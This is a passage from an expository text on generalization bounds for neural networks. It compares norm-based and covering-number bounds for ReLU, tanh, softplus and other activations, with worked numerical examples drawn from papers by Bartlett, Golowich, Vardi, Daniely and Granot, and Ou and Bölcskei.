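The Frobenius norms are 5, 2 and √2, and their product is 14.1. The spectral norms are 4, 2 and √2, and their product is 11.3. The path norm is 14.

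We can make the network deeper without changing the function by inserting seven 2 × 2 identity matrices after the first hidden layer, each followed by ReLU. The first hidden layer's outputs are never negative, so the extra layers leave them unchanged. The table shows the number that each bound multiplies by 1/√m, for inputs of length at most 1.

| Bound | 3 matrices | 10 matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur and colleagues, Frobenius norms | 57 | 81,920 |
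| Golowich and colleagues, Frobenius norms | 43 | 756 |
| Neyshabur and colleagues, path norm | 132 | 16,879 |
| Golowich and colleagues, row sums after rescaling | 61 | 96 |
| Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, without constants and logarithms | 81 | 646 |

The 2×2 identity matrix has Frobenius norm √2, so seven copies multiply the product of the Frobenius norms by 11.3 but leave the path norm and the product of the spectral norms unchanged. The method of Golowich and colleagues therefore works best here with the path norm. At margin 1, the main term of the resulting error bound for the longer network falls below 1 at about 37,000 examples, compared with 27 billion for the oldest Frobenius bound.

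The row for Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky understates their bound because it omits the published constant of 72 and two logarithmic factors. With these included, the term for the shorter network with 10,000 examples and margin 1 is about 740 rather than 0.81. However, their theorem covers any number of classes, while the results in the other rows do not.

Even the best of these norms overstates the network's sensitivity. The function stretches distances by a factor of at most 5, less than half the product of the spectral norms. A network with one hidden layer can compute the same function with path norm 7. The norms depend on the particular weights used to compute a function, and they don't account for cancellation between layers. A bound that counts parameters would probably be tighter still, because the longer network has only 38 weights. Norm-based bounds are meant for networks with far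 more weights than examples.

### Why the product of norms stays

The thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) explains why a bound that uses the margin without the product of norms would be false. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 multiplies every margin by 1,000 and changes no classification. A bound that shrinks as the margin grows, but ignores the norms, would therefore imply an error rate near the training error for every network that classifies its training examples correctly, including one that has memorized random labels.

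Experiments show the same effect. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 photographs with correct labels and with random ones. The margin distributions looked alike in the two cases, but once divided by the norm-based complexity, the margins were clearly smaller for the network trained on random labels. By the same measure, handwritten digits were easier than CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100, which sorts the same kind of photographs into 100 classes, was about as hard as random labels. The bound thus tracks how hard a task is, although its numerical value is far too large to use.

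Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky also prove a lower bound for ReLU. They show that networks whose weight matrices have spectral norms with a product of at most r can compute every linear function a·x with ‖a‖ ≤ r/2. The first hidden layer computes max(0, a·x) and max(0, −a·x), the middle layers copy these two numbers, and the output unit subtracts the second from the first. The first and last matrices have norms √2 · ‖a‖ and √2, and each middle matrix has norm 1, so the product is 2‖a‖.

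The class of ReLU networks is therefore at least as complex as this class of linear functions. If all inputs have length X, the Rademacher complexity of the ReLU class is at least 0.35 · rX/√m, so any valid upper bound on it must grow at least as fast as the product of the norms. In the small network above, r = 11.3, and the lower bound is 4 in the table's units, while the upper bounds are 81 and 646. Most of this difference comes from the correction term, which the lower bound does not show to be necessary.

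Golowich and colleagues show that some correction is necessary, because the complexity can grow like the square root of the width when only the spectral norms are limited. For more than one layer, their example uses an activation that does not act on each coordinate separately. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro later found that limiting the spectral norms can be enough when the activation is smooth. With Frobenius norms, the lower bound does not depend on the width, and it matches the upper bound of Golowich and colleagues except for the depth factor.

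A product of norms grows quickly with depth even when the total size of the weights is fixed. Neyshabur and colleagues prove that if only this total is limited, for example through the sum of the squared weights, the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

A bounded activation does not avoid the product if the only limit is on the product, because a tanh network can have all its weight in the output layer, where no activation bounds the output. But with tanh, separate limits on the layers can help, as Bartlett's theorem for one hidden layer shows.

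The lower bound also applies to the whole class of networks on worst-case data, so it does not rule out smaller bounds for a particular trained network. For example, Nong and Ledent's refined bound replaces part of the product with lengths measured on the training data.

### Newer bounds for ReLU and for other activations

The peeling argument remains a standard tool. The review *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis of very wide networks on it. The review uses ReLU networks with limited norms for regression, and sums of small tanh networks for some differential equations, where the proofs must also control derivatives.

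*On Compatible Generalization Bounds of Deep Residual Networks* (2026) refines one step in deriving such bounds, the contraction inequality, by writing ReLU, leaky ReLU and similar activations as a difference of two simpler functions. The path norm is also used in approximation theory. *Shallow ReLU$^s$ Networks in $L^p$-Type and Sobolev Spaces* (2026) treats it as the finite-width counterpart of the Barron norm, which measures how much weight an infinitely wide network needs to represent a function. The paper bounds the error of networks with one hidden layer that minimize the squared training error plus a multiple of the path norm.

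Papers differ on how much such results depend on ReLU. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) describes the path norm as natural for ReLU because of positive homogeneity, but hard to use for general Lipschitz activations. It then turns to path norms measured from the initial weights. *The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage, not Overfitting* (2025) proves matching upper and lower bounds for deep networks trained with a variant of the path norm as a penalty. These bounds hold for general Lipschitz activations, although the penalty has its special advantages only with ReLU.

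A path norm can limit the complexity of a tanh network, because the proof with row sums assumes only that the activation σ is Lipschitz and that σ(0) = 0. But tanh does not allow weights to be rescaled between layers as ReLU does, so a limit on the path norm is not equivalent to a limit on the row sums. Nakhleh and Nowak avoid this problem by defining their norm through repeated weighted sums of functions rather than through the weights of one network. Their complexity bounds hold for any activation that is Lipschitz on bounded intervals and zero at zero, with constants that often grow only linearly with depth.

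Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis (2025), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks*, give upper and lower bounds side by side. They consider networks with L hidden layers whose largest row sums multiply to at most K, where a row sum below 1 counts as 1. For q input coordinates between −B and B, and an activation with Lipschitz constant 1, the method of Golowich and colleagues gives

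complexity ≤ B · K · √( 2(L + 1 + ln q) / m ).

The proof also needs σ(0) = 0. For ReLU, the complexity is at least K · s/(2√2 · √m), where s is the largest root-mean-square value of any input coordinate. With nine hidden layers and 100 input coordinates that are all 1 or −1, the upper bound is about 15 times the lower bound for any K and m. Leaky ReLU has a lower bound of the same order.

For other activations, Maiale and colleagues assume a positive slope and limited curvature near zero. Their lower bound is then c · K · s²/m for large m, where c depends on the slope and the curvature. At 10,000 examples, this is about 100 times smaller than the ReLU bound, ignoring constants. The bounds differ because two ReLU units can represent a linear function exactly at any scale, while a smooth activation is nearly linear only close to zero. Staying close to zero requires small weights, which leave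 part of the allowance K unused.

However, the weaker rate is not a property of tanh. Suppose a single tanh unit has output weight K and reads one input coordinate that is always 1 or −1. Its output is 0.76 · K in absolute value, and this one function already has a complexity of at least 0.54 · K/√m if complexity is defined with absolute values, as Maiale and colleagues define it. For one hidden layer and a limit on the product of row sums, tanh and ReLU networks therefore have complexities of the same order in K and m.

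## Is it the bounded range or the smoothness that matters?

When a proof limits the row sums in every layer, tanh and ReLU networks satisfy similar bounds. The differences between activations are larger when the limits on the weights are looser. In *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks via Approximate Description Length*, Daniely and Granot (2019) proved a bound that covers the sigmoid but not ReLU. It also covers softplus, which is smooth but unbounded.

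Daniely and Granot consider networks of fixed depth with d inputs between −1 and 1 and d units in each hidden layer. Every weight matrix has a spectral norm below some constant and a Frobenius norm of at most R. Earlier norm-based bounds, such as that of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, required about d²R²/ε² examples for a generalization gap of ε. Daniely and Granot's bound requires only about dR²/ε², apart from constants and logarithms. Since a hidden layer has d² weights, the earlier bounds improved on parameter counting only when R was below 1, while the new bound does so whenever R² is smaller than d.

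### Describing a function in a few bits

The proof counts the bits needed to describe a function approximately. The description is random, and at every input it must give the right value on average, with a standard deviation of at most 1. If the function returns a vector, this limit applies in every direction. A class has approximate description length n if n bits are enough for each of its functions.

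Daniely and Granot describe a weight matrix by drawing one entry at random, with larger entries more likely, and writing down its position and a rounded value. In the resulting sketch of the matrix, every other entry is zero. For the vector (0.6, 0.8), they draw the first coordinate with probability 0.43 and give it the value 1 or 2 at random, with an average of about 1.40. The first coordinate of the sketch is therefore 0.43 · 1.40 ≈ 0.6 on average, and the same calculation gives 0.8 for the second.

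A single sketch is very crude, but an average of several is more accurate. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with Frobenius norm 10, an average of 201 sketches meets the requirement on inputs of length 1. This takes about 10,000 bits, although the matrix has a million entries.

A short description leads to a small cover. Averaging 1/ε² independent descriptions reduces the standard deviation to ε and takes n/ε² bits, which can describe at most 2^(n/ε²) functions. As in Maurey's lemma, at least one outcome of the random draw has an error no larger than the average, so the describable functions form a cover at distance ε. The base-2 logarithm of the covering number is therefore at most n/ε², and by chaining, about n/ε² examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors.

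### Why the proof needs a Taylor series

A linear layer keeps a random description correct on average and multiplies its standard deviation by at most the layer's spectral norm. An activation can make the average wrong. Suppose the true weighted input is 0 and the description gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. After ReLU, these values become 1 and 0, so their average is ½ instead of 0. The same happens with clipped ReLU, so a bounded range does not prevent this error.

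Products do not have this problem. If X₁ and X₂ are independent and both equal x on average, then X₁X₂ equals x² on average. This extends to higher powers and so to a Taylor series. The proof first fixes a rough approximation a of the weighted input x and writes

σ(x) = σ(a) + σ′(a)(x − a) + σ″(a)/2 · (x − a)² + …

It then replaces the n-th power of x − a by the product of n independent estimates.

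The coefficients must not grow too fast, or the sum would vary too much. Daniely and Granot therefore require a strongly bounded activation, meaning that for some B and every n ≥ 1, the n-th derivative is at most n! · Bⁿ in absolute value. The n-th coefficient is then at most Bⁿ, and the terms shrink quickly if a is within about 1/(8B) of x and the estimates are similarly precise. For d = 1,000, the description always includes the first four terms, but it includes each later term only with probability 4⁻ⁿ and scales it up to compensate.

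This condition constrains only the derivatives of σ, starting with the first, so despite its name it does not limit the values of σ. The sigmoid, tanh (a rescaled sigmoid) and softplus (whose derivative is the sigmoid) satisfy it. ReLU and clipped ReLU fail because they have no derivative at zero. The condition is much stronger than smoothness, which concerns only the first derivative.

The range doesn't matter in the rest of the proof either. The number of bits needed to describe a matrix is about R² times the squared length of the vector that enters it. Inputs can have length up to √d and the spectral norms are constant, so the hidden vectors of a softplus network have length at most a constant times √d. Those of a tanh network have length at most √d. Either way, describing each layer takes about dR² bits.

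The smooth function ln(1 + eᵏᶻ)/k approximates ReLU with an error of at most 0.69/k. Errors of this size in d hidden units can change the output by up to about 0.69√d/k, so k must grow like √d to keep the change bounded. B is proportional to k, and each hidden layer multiplies the description length by about B². Covering ReLU this way therefore adds a factor of d even for one hidden layer, which cancels the whole improvement.

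The improvement also requires very wide networks, because the description length contains log(d) raised to the power of the number of weight matrices plus one. With three matrices and d = 1,000, this factor is nearly 10,000 with base-2 logarithms, while the new bound otherwise saves a factor of only 1,000. The earlier bounds also have logarithmic factors, but their powers do not grow with depth in this way.

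R is often too large in practice if it measures the weights themselves. Standard random initialization gives a d × d matrix a Frobenius norm of about √d, so dR² is again about d². The theorem also holds if R limits each matrix's distance from its initial value. Daniely and Granot cite experiments in which this distance was often much smaller than the norm. With d = 1,000 and R = 5, dR² is 25,000, compared with a million weights per layer.

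### The gap between the upper and lower bounds

Daniely and Granot also prove a lower bound for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. For R up to √d, these networks can shatter about dR²/log²(d) points with margin 1, so their fat-shattering dimension at this margin is at least that large. Learning them with common loss functions therefore requires about dR²/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors.

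The proof starts from quadratic functions that are sums of k terms of the form λ(u·x)². These functions have about dk parameters and can shatter about dk/log(d) points whose coordinates are all 1 or −1. A suitable weighted average of ReLUs with different biases equals z² for z between −1 and 1, so ReLU units can replace the squares.

The upper bound covers strongly bounded activations, while the lower bound covers activations that can reproduce z². Daniely and Granot acknowledge a "discrepancy" between the two, and no activation belongs to both families. A strongly bounded activation has a Taylor series around every point, so if an average of its shifted copies equalled z² on an interval, it would equal z² on the whole line. This is impossible because the average has bounded slope and z² does not. Softplus networks might still need just as many examples, since an approximate square could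 be enough for a lower bound.

The lower bound also doesn't show what width contributes, because the width and the length of the inputs both depend on d. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2022) treat the two separately in *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*.

### How a kink makes width costly

Vardi and colleagues consider networks with n hidden units and an output weight vector of length at most b. The hidden weight matrix has spectral norm at most B, and the inputs have length at most X. Without an activation, the network is a linear function with a weight vector of length at most bB, so the bound does not depend on the network's width.

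Applying an activation to each entry of a matrix can greatly increase its spectral norm. Take an n × n matrix whose entries are 1/√n or −1/√n, chosen at random. Its spectral norm stays below a constant on average as n grows, because positive and negative entries mostly cancel. Replacing every entry by its absolute value removes the cancellation, and the spectral norm becomes √n. For n = 10,000, it rises from about 2 to 100. ReLU has a similar effect because max(0, z) = (z + |z|)/2.

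This lets a wide network shatter many points. Take 1,024 hidden units and 1,023 inputs of length 1, all perpendicular to each other. Give every output weight the value 1/32, so that the output weight vector has length 1. There is a table of plus and minus signs with 1,024 rows and 1,023 perpendicular columns, each with 512 plus signs and 512 minus signs. For any choice of points to be labelled "above", we can use the table to set the hidden weights so that

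- each chosen point gives 512 units a weighted input of 1/32 and the other 512 units −1/32;
- every other point gives all units a weighted input of 0.

Because the columns are perpendicular, the hidden matrix has spectral norm 1. With ReLU, the output is 512 · 1/32 · 1/32 = ½ for each chosen point and 0 for the others. The network therefore shatters all 1,023 points with margin ¼. A linear function with a weight vector of length 1 can shatter at most 16 such points. Doubling the width of the ReLU network roughly doubles the number of points.

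The theorem of Vardi and colleagues uses random signs, which allow more points than units. It assumes that σ(0) = 0, that σ has Lipschitz constant 1 between −1 and 1, and that |σ(δ) + σ(−δ)| is at least αδ for all δ between 0 and 1. If the input dimension is large enough and the margin ε is small enough, the class can shatter at least

c · α² · (bBX)² · n/ε²

points for some constant c. ReLU satisfies the condition with α = 1, and leaky ReLU with slope a for negative inputs satisfies it with α = 1 − a.

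The same construction works with clipped ReLU. In the example, the hidden units receive only the values −1/32, 0 and 1/32, and clipped ReLU equals ReLU for all inputs up to 1. The proof of the theorem also uses only the inputs −δ, 0 and δ, with δ below 1. Clipped ReLU networks can therefore shatter as many points, even though their hidden units are bounded.

In the same example, tanh gives an output of exactly 0 for every point, because its values at 1/32 and −1/32 cancel. Softplus, after we subtract its value at zero, gives only 0.004 for the chosen points, because σ(δ) + σ(−δ) is then about δ²/4, which is much smaller than δ when δ is small.

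How much smoothness helps depends on the network's width. Vardi and colleagues describe a smoothed ReLU, built from the error function, that approaches ReLU as a parameter r increases. In the example, the output is 0.009 at r = 1 and 0.41 at r = 100, compared with ½ for ReLU. The hidden inputs shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the width, so at r = 100 the rounded corner would substantially reduce the output only at widths of about 10,000 or more.

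### What a Frobenius limit changes

In the example, the hidden matrix has a Frobenius norm of up to 32. If we scale it down to 1, the output for the chosen points falls from ½ to 0.016, and the network no longer reaches the required margin. Vardi and colleagues prove that a limit on the Frobenius norm is enough for every activation with σ(0) = 0 and Lipschitz constant K. If B now limits the Frobenius norm, about

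(bBXK/ε)²

examples are sufficient, apart from a factor of log³(m). The width does not appear.

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, and later Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, had proved such results using positive homogeneity, which lets one move the length v of a unit's incoming weight vector to its output. For activations without this property, Vardi and colleagues write σ(vz) as v times σ(vz)/v. For ReLU, σ(vz)/v equals σ(z). For tanh, it is a different function of z for each v, but it always has Lipschitz constant 1 and value 0 at 0. The proof covers all functions of one variable with these two properties at once, which adds only the logarithmic factor. It therefore applies equally to ReLU, clipped ReLU, tanh and shifted softplus.

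A spectral limit can also be sufficient when units share weights. In a convolutional layer, every hidden unit applies the same weight vector to a different patch of the input, so the layer cannot contain an arbitrary matrix of signs. When such a layer is followed by a linear output layer, Vardi and colleagues prove a bound that uses only the spectral norm and holds for every Lipschitz activation. The number of examples needed is proportional to the largest number of patches that share an input coordinate, which is 1 if the patches do not overlap.

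### When a spectral limit is enough

Without weight sharing, a limit on the spectral norm can still be enough if the activation has a suitable Taylor series. For example, with the activation z², the output of a network with one hidden layer is a sum of terms uₖ(wₖ·x)², which is a linear function of the products of pairs of input coordinates. The coefficients form the matrix WᵀDW, where W is the hidden weight matrix and D has the output weights on its diagonal. Its Frobenius norm is at most bB², and the vector of coordinate products has norm at most X². The Rademacher complexity is therefore at most bB²X²/√m for any number of hidden units.

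Higher powers work in the same way, and a Taylor series is a sum of powers. If σ(z) = a₁z + a₂z² + … for all z up to BX in absolute value, Vardi and colleagues prove that

(b · S/ε)² examples are enough, with S = |a₁|BX + |a₂|(BX)² + …,

provided that the sum S is finite. ReLU has no such series because of its kink at zero.

For tanh, S equals tan(BX), which is about 1.6 at BX = 1 and 14 at BX = 1.5, and becomes infinite at π/2, or about 1.57. For the sigmoid and softplus, the series converges only when BX is below π. Daniely and Granot avoid this restriction by expanding the activation around a different point for each weighted input, but their bound depends on the Frobenius norm. In Daniely and Granot's setting, X can be √d, so BX is usually far too large for Vardi and colleagues' theorem to cover these three activations.

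The error function, which is bounded and S-shaped like tanh, has a series that works for every BX, and so does the unbounded smoothed ReLU built from it. However, S can grow very quickly. For the smoothed ReLU with b = 1, BX = 1 and ε = 0.1, the published estimate of S gives about 410 examples at r = 1 and 19 billion at r = 3. At r = 3, the smoothed ReLU is within 0.1 of ReLU everywhere.

The table shows how the number of shattered points depends on the width when the only limit on the hidden matrix is a bound on its spectral norm.

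| | Taylor series at zero | Kink at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Tanh: no growth with width if BX is below π/2 | Clipped ReLU: grows with width |
| Unbounded | Softplus: no growth with width if BX is below π | ReLU: grows with width |

For these limits on the weights, smoothness matters and a bounded range does not. Bartlett's theorem on one hidden layer, which limits only the sum of the absolute output weights, requires a bounded range but not smoothness, so it covers clipped ReLU but not softplus. The two results are compatible because this sum grows like the square root of the width in the example (it is 32 at 1,024 units), so Bartlett's bound also grows with the width.

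Some activations fit neither column of the table. If a short piece of a parabola replaces the corner of ReLU, the derivative becomes Lipschitz, but the Taylor series at zero matches the function only on that piece. If BX extends beyond the piece, neither the lower bound nor the upper bound for smooth activations applies. Vardi and colleagues leave open which activations allow bounds based only on the spectral norm, and they extend their result to deeper networks only for powers such as z².

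### Covering ReLU without a Taylor series

In a later paper, Daniely and Granot (2022), in *On the Sample Complexity of Two-Layer Networks*, extend approximate description length to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They replace the Taylor series by a sequence of corrections. Let sᵢ be the estimate of a unit's weighted input that comes from averaging 2ⁱ sketches of its weights. Then

σ(sₖ) = σ(s₀) + [σ(s₁) − σ(s₀)] + … + [σ(sₖ) − σ(sₖ₋₁)].

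The description includes the i-th correction only with probability 2⁻ⁱ and multiplies it by 2ⁱ, which leaves the average unchanged. Later corrections require more sketches but appear less often, so each adds about the same number of bits on average. Because σ is Lipschitz, later corrections are also smaller, and each adds only a limited amount to the variance. With 1,000 inputs and 60,000 examples, 26 corrections are enough. The remaining error is so small that the description can store it separately for each example in few bits.

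To describe the whole network, Daniely and Granot pick one hidden unit at random and describe only that unit, scaled up to give the right average. With an activation of Lipschitz constant K, the number of examples is about

K²X²R²r²/ε²,

apart from logarithms, one of which contains the width. Here R limits the Frobenius distance of the hidden weights from their initial values, and r does the same for the output weights.

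The result treats the initial weights as constants, which hides a dependence on the width. One step of the proof adds the squared Frobenius norm of the initial hidden matrix to R². For a standard initialization with 1,000 hidden units, this squared norm is about 1,000, while R² is only 25 for R = 5. The problem seems easy to fix, because the term comes from the squared length of the initial matrix's output for an input, and the much smaller spectral norm already limits this length.

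Describing one unit at a time works only if the activation acts on each unit separately. Daniely and Granot prove that for some Lipschitz activations that act on the whole hidden vector, the number of examples must grow linearly with the width, even when the width is exponential in the number of inputs.

*Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* gives a bound that doesn't depend on width for networks with one hidden layer and nonzero initial weights, but only if the activation's derivative is Lipschitz. The paper leaves open whether this condition is necessary. If the fix described above works, smoothness can improve the dependence on width by at most logarithmic factors in this setting.

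### Deeper ReLU networks

Daniely and Granot say they believe that similar bounds hold for networks with more than one hidden layer and any Lipschitz activation applied to each unit separately, but they do not prove it. One likely difficulty is that a description of a hidden vector must have a small standard deviation in every direction. A function with a kink can make errors add up that would otherwise have cancelled across units, as happens with the matrix of random signs.

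*Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity* also contains a bound for deep networks that does not depend on the width and holds for any Lipschitz activation with σ(0) = 0. However, this bound includes the product of the Frobenius norms of all the layers, like the earlier ReLU bound of Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, and it measures the weights from zero instead of from their initial values. The refined ReLU bound in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* keeps this product.

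With h hidden layers and constant spectral norms, the product leads to about dR²ʰ/ε² examples instead of dR²/ε². The table gives the values for d = 1,000 and R = 5, omitting constants, logarithms and the factor 1/ε². All three columns use the weights' distance from zero.

| Hidden layers | Counting weights | Product of Frobenius norms | Strongly bounded activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 25,000 | 25,000 |
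| 2 | 2 million | 625,000 | 25,000 |
| 3 | 3 million | 15.6 million | 25,000 |

Only the first two columns of bounds are available for ReLU. With one hidden layer, the product bound matches the bound for smooth activations. With two layers, it is 25 times as large, and with three it is worse than the bound from counting weights. The lower bound of about dR² does not show that ReLU needs these extra examples, so the difference may come from the proofs.

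In 2023, *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity* still listed deeper networks with nonzero initial weights as an open problem. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) bounds the Rademacher complexity of deep ReLU networks without an explicit dependence on depth, but only for weights near their random initial values. This bound therefore does not settle whether about dR²/ε² examples are enough for every deep ReLU network within the norm limits.

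## Can a ReLU network be made bounded by other means?

Hoeffding's inequality and the bounds based on Rademacher complexity need a loss with a limited range. A network with tanh units in its last hidden layer has a bounded loss if its output weights are limited. For example, if the absolute values of these weights add up to at most 5, the output stays between −5 and 5, so the squared loss is at most 36 for labels between −1 and 1. With ReLU units in the last hidden layer, the squared loss has no upper limit.

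Without a limit on the weights, no finite bound on a ReLU network's generalization gap can hold with probability 95%, even for one network chosen before seeing the data. Suppose the input x is 1 with probability 1 in 100,000 and 0 otherwise, and the correct answer is always 0. The network f(x) = 1,000 · max(0, x) is right when x = 0 and outputs 1,000 when x = 1, so its expected squared loss is 1,000,000/100,000 = 10. A training set of 10,000 examples has a 90% chance of not containing x = 1, in which case the training loss is 0 and the generalization gap is 10. Increasing the weight from 1,000 to a million raises the gap to 10 million with the same probability.

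The tanh network with output weights adding up to 5 has a loss of at most 25 on these data, so the rare input adds at most 0.00025 to its expected loss. The output weights must also be limited, because 1,000 · tanh(x) outputs 762 at x = 1.

### A bounded loss

The simplest remedy is to use a bounded loss, such as the ramp loss with margin γ from the bounds for recurrent networks. In binary classification, outputs of 1,000 and 0.001 with the wrong sign then both have a loss of 1. The ramp loss is never smaller than the 0-1 classification error, so an upper bound on the expected ramp loss is also an upper bound on the error rate.

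Training can use a loss other than the ramp loss, which has zero slope on badly misclassified examples, so those examples contribute nothing to the gradient. A bound that holds for every network in the class also holds for one trained with another loss.

The ramp loss does not measure the size of an error, so it is of little use for regression. Its Lipschitz constant is 1/γ, so the size of the weights still matters relative to γ.

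Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It has no upper limit in general, but limiting the network's outputs makes it bounded. Zhang and Kileel (2023), in *Covering Number of Real Algebraic Varieties and Beyond*, note that if the outputs for the D classes all lie between −t and t, the loss lies between 0 and 2t + ln D. For ten classes and t = 5, this upper bound is about 12.3.

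### Clipping the output

Clipping an output z to the interval [−E, E] replaces it with max(−E, min(E, z)). This never increases the distance between two outputs. For example, with E = 1, the outputs 3 and 0.5 become 1 and 0.5, so their distance falls from 2.5 to 0.5. Clipping every function in a cover of the original networks therefore gives a cover of the clipped networks at the same distance, with no more functions.

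If the correct answers lie between −E and E, clipping cannot increase the squared error on any example either. In the example above, clipping to [−1, 1] reduces the expected loss from 10 to 0.00001. A ReLU network can even do the clipping itself, with two more hidden units, because

max(−1, min(1, z)) = −1 + max(0, z + 1) − max(0, z − 1).

Clipping requires knowing the range of the correct answers. It is also not enough by itself to bound the squared loss if the labels contain unbounded noise. Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, treat this case by measuring the distance to the true function instead of the noisy labels. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the expected squared distance is at most

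C · (1 + σ² + R²) · ( ε² + (log N + 1)/m ).

Here C is a constant, m is the number of examples, ε is the distance within which some network in the class approximates the true function, and N is the covering number at distance ε². R is the largest absolute value that the true function or any network in the class can take.

If the true function lies between −1 and 1, clipping the networks to this interval gives R = 1. Without clipping, R can be very large even for small weights. A ReLU network with one input, ten weight matrices, three units per hidden layer, and all weights and biases equal to 1 outputs 49,207 at x = 1, so R² is at least 2.4 billion.

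Clipping the output does not make every class of ReLU networks learnable. A class with unlimited hidden units and hidden weights is still too large after clipping, as explained in the discussion of Bartlett's theorem. A bounded loss does not solve this problem either, so the proof still needs a limit on the network's size or weights.

### Limiting the inputs and the weights

Limiting the inputs and weights of a ReLU network bounds the output of every layer, as in the grid covers described earlier. The inputs are often bounded already, as with the pixel values of a photograph. The bound on the outputs grows exponentially with depth, but in the grid covers it appears only inside a logarithm.

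Ou and Bölcskei prove that this growth cannot disappear from the logarithm. For ReLU networks with L weight matrices, at most W units per layer, weights and biases of at most B (at least 1) in absolute value, and inputs between 0 and 1, the base-2 logarithm of the covering number at distance ε is at most a constant times

W²L · log( (W + 1)ᴸ · Bᴸ / ε ),

and for W and L of at least 60 it is also at least a smaller constant times the same expression. The upper bound comes from rounding the weights to a grid, as in earlier covers. The lower bound was new.

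The two bounds grow at the same rate, but their published constants are 30 and about 1/92,000,000, so they differ by a factor of about 2.8 billion. Ou and Bölcskei did not try to narrow this gap.

The lower bound comes from zigzag functions of one input. The first half of the layers can produce any zigzag with a number of corners proportional to W²L, as long as its height is small. The second half amplifies it, with each layer multiplying the height by about W/2 even if no weight exceeds 1. Taller zigzags allow more distinguishable heights at each corner. H possible heights at each of n corners give Hⁿ different functions, and the logarithm of Hⁿ is n · log H. Apart from the part of log H that depends on ε, n is proportional to W²L and log H to L · log(WB).

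This construction needs an unbounded activation. A tanh network with the same limits cannot produce an output above (W + 1)B at any depth, so it cannot make the tall zigzags. Clipping the ReLU network's outputs also removes these zigzags.

However, clipping doesn't help much at small distances. Ou and Bölcskei use the fact that large enough ReLU networks with weights of at most 1 can approximate every function on [0, 1] with Lipschitz constant 1 and values between −1 and 1 to within about 1/(W²L² log W). The clipped networks approximate these functions at least as well. Any cover of the clipped networks at this distance therefore also covers the Lipschitz functions at a comparable distance, so the logarithm of its size must be at least about W²L² log W. The upper bound for the unclipped networks has the same order at this distance, so clipping can reduce this logarithm by at most a constant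 factor.

### Unlimited weights and clipped outputs

Without a limit on the weights, even the family of functions c · max(0, x), with c > 0, has no finite cover. Ou and Bölcskei prove that if the width and depth are fixed, networks with unlimited weights and outputs clipped to [−1, 1] have a finite cover for every input distribution, including those with unbounded support.

The proof starts from a known bound on the VC dimension of ReLU networks, which limits the fat-shattering dimension of the clipped networks to about W²L² log(WL). A theorem by Shahar Mendelson and Roman Vershynin then converts this limit into a bound on the size of a cover. The theorem applies because clipping makes the networks bounded.

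| Weights | Output | Logarithm of the covering number, apart from constants |
|---|---|---|
| At most B | Not clipped | W²L · log((W + 1)ᴸBᴸ/ε), upper and lower bound |
| Unlimited | Not clipped | Infinite |
| Unlimited | Clipped | W²L² · log(WL) · log(1/ε), upper bound only |

The last row measures distance by the root-mean-square difference over the inputs. The largest difference would not work because unlimited weights allow a clipped network to jump almost vertically from 0 to 1. Two networks that jump at x = 0.5 and x = 0.501 differ by almost 1 at some inputs, so no finite cover can include all such networks. Their root-mean-square difference is only about 0.03 when the inputs are spread evenly over [0, 1].

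The bound for unlimited weights doesn't contain B, so it can be smaller than the bound for limited weights. For 60 matrices, width 100 and ε = 0.01, it is smaller once B exceeds about 10²³, if the constants are equal. For realistic weights, limiting them gives the smaller cover.

### A regression rate without extra logarithms

Ou and Bölcskei use the cover for limited weights to estimate a function on [0, 1] from noisy values. The true function has Lipschitz constant 1 and values between −1 and 1. The networks have a fixed width, weights of at most 1 and outputs clipped to [−1, 1], and training picks the network with the smallest squared error. With m examples, the expected squared distance between this network and the true function is at most a constant times m^(−2/3), which is the best rate any method can achieve. The constant depends only on the noise.

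The proof balances two errors. With L weight matrices, some network approximates the true function to within about 1/L², which adds about 1/L⁴ to the squared distance. The logarithm of the covering number grows like L², which adds about L²/m. The two terms are equal when L = m^(1/6), and each is then m^(−2/3). With a million examples, and ignoring constants, this gives ten layers and an expected squared distance of 0.0001.

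The best earlier bound for such very deep networks had an extra factor of (log m)⁶, which is about 7 million for a million examples with natural logarithms. It used the VC dimension because the networks in its approximation argument could have arbitrarily large weights. Ou and Bölcskei instead use an approximation result in which networks with weights of at most 1 reach the same accuracy of about 1/L². In this problem, limiting the weights affects only constants.

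The constants are large, though. The theorem uses networks at least 61 units wide. With a million examples, they have more than 1,200 weight matrices and more than 4 million weights to estimate a function of one variable.

### Replacing ReLU by a rational function

Zhang and Kileel instead obtain covers by counting how often planes cut a set. For example, almost every line in the plane meets a circle in at most two points. Their theorem uses this count, the circle's dimension and the size of a square that contains the circle. For a circle of radius 1, it gives a cover of at most 226 points at distance 0.1. About 32 points are enough, so this bound is loose, but it does not require the circle's length or curvature.

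The same idea applies to networks whose activation is a rational function, meaning one polynomial divided by another. For a fixed sample, the outputs on all the sample points form one long vector that depends on the weights. All the vectors that the network can produce form a set whose dimension is at most the number of weights, and the degrees of the polynomials limit how many pieces a plane can cut from it. For P weights, L layers, at most d units per layer and activations of degree s, the Rademacher complexity is at most about

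√( P · L · ln(sd) / m ),

provided that the loss has a fixed range and Lipschitz constant, the final output stays in a fixed interval, and m is not exponentially larger than the network. Neither the weights nor the inputs need a limit. The hidden activations may be unbounded, as z² is, and need no Lipschitz constant. The degree does the work here, and sine has no finite degree, which is why a bounded sine function could still lead to an infinite VC dimension.

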